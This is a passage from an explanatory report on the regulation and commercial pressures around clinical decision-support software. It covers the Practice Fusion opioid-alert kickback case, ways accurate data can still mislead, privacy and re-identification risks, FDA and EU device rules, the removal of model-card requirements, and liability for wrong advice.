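These rules would probably have stopped the hydroxychloroquine paper, because Surgisphere would have had to open its database to a second author. They would work less well against a careful forgery, since the second author could be shown an invented file. A better check is to ask the hospitals. Watson and colleagues wanted the totals for each hospital and the data-sharing agreements. With a list of the hospitals' names, anyone could have asked the three in Turkey how many Covid-19 patients they had admitted by 15 March and whether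 they had ever sent Surgisphere a record. The retractions did not establish what the database contained or whether somebody had invented the patients.

A forgery on this scale would be harder to hide in Epic's Cosmos, because the hospitals know they contribute to it and their own researchers query it. A doctor using a smaller company's database lacks that assurance unless the company names its sources.

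### Pain alerts that an opioid maker paid for

Nobody questioned whether the patients in the Practice Fusion case were real. Prictor (2022) explains in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* that the company gave doctors its records software free and earned its money from advertising. According to the criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), in autumn 2013 it began asking a drug company to pay for an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more of the drug company's opioids. Later Justice Department charges identify the drug company, called "Pharma Co. X" in the 2020 charges, as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

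Filter reports that the two companies closed the deal in early 2016. Purdue's marketing department paid nearly $1 million and helped design the alert. Practice Fusion had promoted it as a good investment because doctors would prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours.

The doctor saw a pop-up question about the patient's level of pain. A menu then listed treatments, from referral to a pain specialist to an opioid prescription, according to a Bloomberg report in BenefitsPRO (2020). Prictor writes that the menu presented opioids as equal to exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy and non-opioid painkillers, although guidelines for chronic pain did not.

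By the end of 2016 the alert had reached 97,000 healthcare providers during 21 million visits. By spring 2019 it had appeared 230 million times. Prictor, citing the criminal charges, reports an estimate that the alerts led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions, most of which federal health programmes paid for.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted to the kickback scheme and agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* breaks down the sum:

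| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25.4 million |
| Forfeited proceeds of the crime | nearly $1 million |
| Civil settlement with the federal government | about $113.4 million |
| Civil settlement with states | up to $5.2 million |

Most of the money was for a civil settlement that covered the opioid alert as well as allegations that Practice Fusion had dishonestly obtained government certification for its software and had made 13 similar deals for other alerts between 2014 and 2019. Prosecutors said it had let drug companies choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and sometimes write the text. Apart from what Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case, these remain allegations that no court has ruled on.

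Practice Fusion avoided a criminal trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while a company meets certain conditions. An independent organisation had to approve any sponsored alert before the company could use it. Practice Fusion also had to publish documents from the case. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, links to more than 400 of them. In its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Purdue later agreed to plead guilty to three conspiracies, one of which concerned its payments to Practice Fusion.

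### An effect too small for one doctor to notice

Even 100,000 extra prescriptions would be one for every 2,300 alerts. If the 97,000 providers of 2016 had written them all, each would have written about one extra prescription in three years. No doctor could have noticed that, and each could honestly have said that the alert made no difference. Nationally, the alert may still have led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions for addictive drugs.

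The companies could look for the alert's effect because they had data on both the targeted providers and their peers. Filter reports that they found the targeted providers prescribed extended-release opioids at higher rates than their peers did. Some of that gap may have existed before the alert, if the targeted providers saw more patients in pain.

Outsiders had much less to examine in the Practice Fusion case than Surgisphere's critics did, because they could see only a menu on a screen and had no paper to scrutinise. Prictor writes that it is unclear how the scheme came to light. She notes that whistle-blowers started at least two of four big American fraud cases against medical software vendors, and that American law gives them a share of the money recovered, a reward Australia does not offer. She suggests that drug companies in Australia should disclose any payment to a software vendor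 that influences the design of health records.

Prictor also sees no reason to think Practice Fusion was an isolated case, since its settlement covered deals with other drug companies. But all of those deals involved the same vendor. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* counts six records vendors that settled with the government, for a total of $379.8 million. Five of the six settlements involved alleged kickbacks, most of them to promote the vendor's own product, and only one concerned prescribing. Paid alerts may be rare, or investigators may rarely find them.

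### How true figures can still mislead

The two cases call for different safeguards. Suppose a company makes blood-pressure drug A and pays for a tool that compares treatments. In this invented example, the true results for similar patients, free of confounding, are:

| | Blood pressure under control | Fainting |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A (the sponsor's) | 60% | 6% |
| Drug B | 50% | 6% |
| Drug C | 65% | 3% |

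The crudest way to favour drug A would be to enter *false data*, such as a false success rate of 75%. An auditor could discover this by comparing the database with hospital records. Surgisphere's papers contained false data in the sense that some of their figures could not have been true, however those figures came about.

The sponsor could also pay for a comparison of A with B that leaves out C. This is a *sponsored choice of comparator*. The result, 60% against 50%, is correct, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the data, the code or the statistics. A doctor who saw only this result might well choose A, although C works better and causes less fainting. To spot the problem, the doctor has to know that C is a reasonable alternative and wonder why it is missing.

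A sponsor can also choose the question. Practice Fusion's alert made doctors stop to assess pain during visits that might have been about something else, which gave them more occasions to prescribe an opioid.

With *selective display*, the analyst studies all three drugs and both outcomes, but the screen shows only the results in which A beats B. The full analysis may be excellent, so only someone who can compare it with what doctors saw would find the fault. Practice Fusion's menu had a related flaw, because it listed opioids beside better-supported treatments without showing the difference in evidence.

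Neither of these last two methods requires lying about a patient. ProCARE's evidence certificates would not prevent them, because the analysis would support every claim.

### Alerts for life-science companies

In May 2026 Atropos Health, which sells ChatRWD, and the consulting firm Guidehouse launched a product that sends alerts to doctors inside the patient's record (Health IT Outcomes, *Atropos Health And Guidehouse Launch Point-Of-Care Clinical Decision Support Solution*). Its customers are life-science companies, such as drug makers. It uses models trained on claims and health records to find patients who may have an undiagnosed or undertreated disease. The alerts can suggest screening, a referral or a change of treatment.

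The customer's "field teams" also receive information about treatment patterns to help them engage with doctors more effectively. A Guidehouse partner says the product has "measurable clinical and commercial impact". The same announcement lists "Green Button", the name of the 2014 proposal for a neutral summary of similar patients, as a trademark of Atropos, which also sells alerts to industry.

People with rare diseases can wait years for a diagnosis, and a model that finds them sooner would help both them and the company that makes the treatment. Somebody also has to pay for this work. There is no evidence that Atropos or Guidehouse has let a customer bias an alert.

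The announcement describes the customers' strategies as "compliant" but does not explain how the two companies keep a customer's interests out of the advice. It leaves open:

- who decides which patients trigger an alert
- whether the alert can recommend a competitor's drug, or no drug
- whether the doctor sees who paid for it
- whether anyone independent approves it before doctors see it

The choice of which patients to flag matters even if every prediction is sound. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have an undiagnosed disease. With a strict cut-off, the model flags 1,000 people, 500 of whom have the disease, and with a loose one it flags 10,000, of whom 900 have it. Loosening the cut-off finds 400 more patients who may need the sponsor's drug, but it also sends 8,600 more people without the disease for tests. That may be worthwhile if the disease is deadly and the test is a cheap blood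 sample, but it probably isn't if the test is a biopsy. The sponsor gains from the extra diagnoses and bears little of the cost of the extra tests, so someone else should set the cut-off.

Atropos and Guidehouse say that their product covers design, deployment and measurement. They could start each alert in randomly chosen clinics, as Epic could with its tools, and publish the alert's effects on both prescriptions and patients' health. This would show whether an alert that increases a drug's sales also helps the people who take it.

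### Advertising beside an answer

Advertising pays for OpenEvidence, as it did for Practice Fusion. On present evidence, that is the only resemblance. Practice Fusion's crime was taking money to let a sponsor shape what looked like neutral medical guidance, not selling advertisements. A labelled advertisement beside an answer is different because the doctor can see that someone paid for it.

An advertisement could still influence a doctor without changing the answer, just by appearing next to it while the doctor is deciding. If OpenEvidence randomly chose which doctors saw the advertisement, it could measure how much prescribing changed. It has enough users to detect effects far too small for any one doctor to notice.

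Outsiders could test whether advertising affects OpenEvidence's answers. They could ask it Feng and colleagues' published questions again after a new drug advertising campaign starts, and count how often the old and new answers mention the advertised drug and its competitors. Model updates and new research would also change the answers, so they would need to compare the results with those for drugs that had no campaign. A company that promises to keep advertisers away from its answers could run this test itself and publish the results.

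## Privacy law and medical-device rules

Practice Fusion's kickback would have been a crime even if its pain alert had given good advice. A company or hospital that takes no sponsor's money still faces two legal questions: whether a clinician may use other people's records to treat a patient, and whether the software is a medical device.

### Treating one patient with another's records

The main American privacy rule comes from HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The rule applies to hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. They need a patient's written permission for many uses of the record, but not for treatment. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, has confirmed that this includes treatment of other people, so a doctor can, for example, share a patient's information with a doctor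 who is treating the patient's relative.

Frankovich therefore had a reasonable legal basis for searching 98 charts to treat another child. It is less clear whether the same provision covers a search of millions of charts, since HHS's example involves only one relative. Hospitals must also limit each employee's access to what the job requires. In the 2019 forum thread that Shah started about consultation services, Vojtech Huser recalled asking the Marshfield Clinic's lawyers whether an AI system could use earlier patients' charts for a current case, but he did not report their answer. He also wondered whether a doctor could open a similar patient's chart to learn from it.

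Most services avoid the problem by using *de-identified data*, which HIPAA does not restrict. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and any date more exact than a year. It can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

The first way makes many clinical questions impossible to answer. If the records give only years, nobody can find strokes that occurred within three months of a glipizide prescription. Under the second way, the hospital can move all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days. A prescription on 3 March and a stroke on 20 April might become 14 February and 3 April, which are still 48 days apart.

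### When a query becomes research

HIPAA and the federal ethics rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The same query may therefore count as research or not, depending on its purpose. A doctor who counts clots in past patients' records to decide how to treat one girl is providing care. A hospital that analyses its procalcitonin results to improve its own practice is usually doing quality improvement, which HIPAA also allows without patients' permission. If the doctor or the hospital sets out to publish the analysis as a finding for others, it is research.

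Research on identifiable records generally needs the patients' permission or a waiver from an ethics board (an *institutional review board* in the US). Research on fully de-identified records usually needs neither.

Stanford's consultation service had approval from its institutional review board from the start in 2017. That doesn't show that every consultation needed approval, because Callahan and colleagues were also studying the service itself. They recorded why doctors asked and what they did with the answers, which was plainly research. They checked whether a search had found the right patients by looking at anonymised charts.

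Care can quickly turn into research. Most of the service's completed consultations guided further research, counting those where the doctor planned to seek approval to study the question further. Asking for approval again at that stage is sensible, because a doctor who starts with one patient in mind may not notice when the purpose changes.

### Europe's permit system

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, allows the use of health data for medical treatment but leaves unclear whether one person's data may be used to treat another, and national laws differ. The EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space (2025/327) covers data that hospitals and others must make available through new national access bodies. Article 53(1)(f) permits the use of other people's health data from this source to improve care and treatment. datos.gob.es, the Spanish government's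 open-data site, lists this as a permitted purpose, along with research and training AI systems, and lists marketing as prohibited.

The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025. Most of its rules on such secondary uses apply from 26 March 2029, and those for genetic data and some other categories apply from 26 March 2031. The European Commission must publish the application forms and technical requirements by March 2027.

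Even with permission to use the data, getting an answer can take months. Someone who wants only statistics submits a request under Article 69. The access body has three months to assess the request and then, where possible, answers within another three. That would have been far too slow for the girl with lupus.

A hospital could instead apply for a data permit, which lets named people analyse records inside a secure computer system. A permit can last ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more. With a permit, a consultation team might answer new questions in days, although the access body would have to check every download for personal data. It is difficult to get a permit for questions nobody has asked yet, because the applicant must show that the data are necessary and proportionate for the stated purpose.

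Article 71 lets anyone opt out at any time without giving a reason, and change their mind later. Countries may override an opt-out for certain public-health purposes and important research, but not for improving care under Article 53(1)(f). But an opt-out doesn't affect permits that the access body has already issued. A patient who opts out the day after a hospital gets a ten-year permit could have their record in use for the whole ten years, or for twenty if the hospital gets the extension.

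### Three patients with a rare disease

A table without names can still identify someone. In an invented example, a doctor searches a regional database for patients with a rare muscle disease. The search returns three patients, one of whom has been treated for alcohol dependence. The doctor repeats the search for patients under 60 and gets two, neither of whom has had that treatment. The third patient must therefore be 60 or over and have been treated for alcohol dependence. If only one person of that age in the region has the disease, a neighbour could probably name them.

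The usual protection is a *minimum cell size*, a rule that hides any count below a set number. HIPAA doesn't set one, but the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, hides counts from 1 to 10 in the data it releases. That rule would block both of the doctor's queries.

It would not block every attack. Suppose the database held 40 patients with the disease, 15 of whom had been treated for alcohol dependence. Of the 39 who were under 60, 14 had been treated. Every count is above 10, but subtracting the second set of counts from the first still reveals that the one patient aged 60 or over was treated for alcohol dependence. To prevent this, the software has to compare each query with earlier ones.

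The rule also hides the cases for which doctors most want help. Only ten of the 98 children with lupus at Packard had clots, so a minimum of 11 would have removed every clot count from Frankovich's table. In the pancreatitis row, five children had clots and three did not. Raising both numbers above 10 at the same rates would take the records of four hospitals the size of Packard.

Adding random noise to each count is an alternative, but it has a similar drawback. If noise changed those counts by one in either direction, the clot rate for pancreatitis could appear to be anywhere from 50% (4 of 8) to 75% (6 of 8). The same noise would not visibly change the rate for 500 clots in 800 children. For rare cases, the least damaging solution may be to let a small team inside the hospital see the exact counts and advise the doctor, as the Stanford team could. Callahan and colleagues required at least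 100 patients for some of their tests, but they did so for statistical reasons, not for privacy.

### Four conditions for escaping device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In December 2016 Congress exempted some *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

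1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as published studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
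4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency reads the conditions. FDA issued it on 6 January and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA did not ask for public comment on the 6 January version, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

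The previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the 2022 version, software failed the third condition if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or a single recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA still reads the condition that way in principle, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

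### The conditions applied to three products

The guidance describes types of software, not brands, so the verdicts below are a reading of it and not FDA decisions.

| Condition | Literature summary | On-demand record study | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met | Met if it uses only coded records | Met if it uses single readings, not continuous monitoring |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Arguable | Met |
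| 3. Supports a professional | Met if it offers options | Met if it compares treatments without choosing one | Not enforced for some longer-term risks |
| 4. Basis open to review | Met if the decision isn't urgent | Doubtful | Depends on what the doctor can see |

A literature summary such as OpenEvidence's is the easiest to defend as exempt, because FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers on related topics. Linked citations help with the fourth condition because the doctor can open the papers. An answer that simply told the doctor to stop an 84-year-old's statin would be harder to defend, since continuing it is also reasonable.

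An on-demand record study, such as one from ChatRWD, fits the conditions less well. For the second condition, FDA expects information other than the patient's own to resemble published studies and guidelines, and to be "independently verified and validated as accurate, reliable, not omitting material information". Nobody has independently verified a study that a program has just produced. If the records lack stone size, the study also omits material information.

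The company could reply that FDA accepts statistical modelling as a basis for recommendations, provided the doctor gets a plain description of the method, the data and the tests of its accuracy. The report would also have to show what is missing from the records. A company that published its false-positive rate on known comparisons would have a much better case. Without that rate, the fourth condition seems to require doctors to make a judgement they can't make, and many of the doctors in the Pakistani trial missed even errors they could have recognised.

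Whether FDA enforces its device rules for risk-prediction software can depend on how far ahead the software predicts. FDA gives the example of software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It doesn't intend to enforce the rules for that software, but it would if the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. It also doesn't intend to enforce them for a program that estimates the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but it would for one that uses near real-time measurements to guide an immediate response. By this reasoning, a two-year stroke risk from Epic's Curiosity could escape enforcement, but a sepsis alarm probably could not. Curiosity would still have to give doctors a basis for its prediction that they could review, and "9 of 60 simulated futures" barely explains the prediction.

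FDA justifies the time limit by citing automation bias, which it expects to grow when a doctor has no time to consider other information. This is sensible, but it means that software sold to help with urgent decisions like Frankovich's would fail the fourth condition and count as a device, even though an urgent case with no published evidence inspired the Green Button.

The guidance also does not address the labelling rules for decision support that a drug company distributes or pays someone else to distribute, as in the Practice Fusion case. A sponsored alert could meet all four conditions and still have to satisfy other rules.

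### The end of the federal model card

Software that falls outside device rules can still be regulated as part of a records system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies records systems, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified systems that offer a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it, often called a *model card*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these facts cover, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

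ONC is now abolishing both requirements. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ASTP/ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still removes the model cards. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors at GAO.

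ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost discouraged investment, and that FDA and a federal rule against discrimination already deal with the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor software, not bedside doctors.

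That objection is stronger than ONC's first reason. A doctor doesn't read the inspection report on a scanner either, but someone at the hospital should. ONC's third reason also has a gap, because much decision support is exempt from FDA's device rules, and the discrimination rule covers unfair treatment, not the accuracy of predictions. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large university hospital probably has the staff to do this, but a small rural one may not. In June, Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector had asked HHS for help evaluating AI tools.

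### European device law and the AI Act

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. It generally treats software as a medical device if the software supplies information for diagnosing or treating a particular patient, but not if it only searches for and retrieves documents. Most software that counts as a device needs approval from an outside body before sale. Software that produces a record study or a predicted risk would probably count as a device, and software that fits a literature summary to one patient's record might too.

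The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in devices that need such approval as high-risk. The makers of these devices must also manage risks from the AI, control the quality of training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed that the duties no longer apply to medical devices directly, though they could still be imposed through device law.

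### Lighter or stricter rules

People who want lighter rules argue that heavy requirements slow the adoption of tools that could help patients, as DHInsights explains. Delay can also harm patients whose doctors are left without a tool. HHS puts the savings from ONC's rule at $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this figure represents savings of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% a year, from all the changes in the rule. The saving from dropping model cards alone must be smaller. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of records systems, welcomed several of the changes while it was still studying the rule.

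The best argument for stricter rules is that errors in these tools are hard for outsiders to see. Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helped decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved 58% of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. The public learned this only because officials had kept records and a campaign group sued to get them. The tools in that pilot handled insurance decisions, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate clinical advice is, but they show why someone needs to record these tools' errors.

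Approval before sale is poorly suited to a tool that runs a different study for every question, because a regulator can't check each answer in advance. The regulator could instead require the maker to rerun comparisons with known results after each update and publish the error rate. Hospital committees could then use this rate without hiring their own statisticians.

### Who pays when the answer is wrong

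American courts have decided very few cases about AI advice, so most of what follows comes from general law. Courts judge a doctor who follows a wrong answer from the software by the usual test of whether a reasonably careful colleague would have done the same. Following the software's recommendation is not a defence in itself. A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, and a patient might also sue it for choosing or monitoring the software badly.

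The software's maker is harder to sue. American courts have often been reluctant to treat information or software as a product, and the maker can argue that the doctor was supposed to review the advice. The fourth condition for exemption from device rules supports that argument, because it exempts only software that the doctor is not meant to rely on primarily. The maker's contract with the hospital may also shift the cost of a claim from one to the other.

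Even if a court is sympathetic, a patient may be unable to prove causation. Suppose a urologist trusts the misleading overall figures and chooses keyhole surgery for a kidney stone. With the same mix of stones, keyhole surgery fails in 22.1% of patients and open surgery in 16.7%. If the operation fails, the chance that the choice caused the failure is about (22.1 − 16.7) ÷ 22.1, or 24%. American civil courts normally require more than 50%, so by this calculation the wrong choice must more than double the risk. Some states allow claims for a lost chance of recovery, but in the others a tool could cause many failures without any patient being able to prove that it caused theirs.

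The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and makes its maker liable for injuries from defects even if the maker was not negligent. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It does not treat pure information as a product, so the maker of a literature summary may argue that it sells only information. A maker whose software calculates a patient's risk would find that argument much harder to win.
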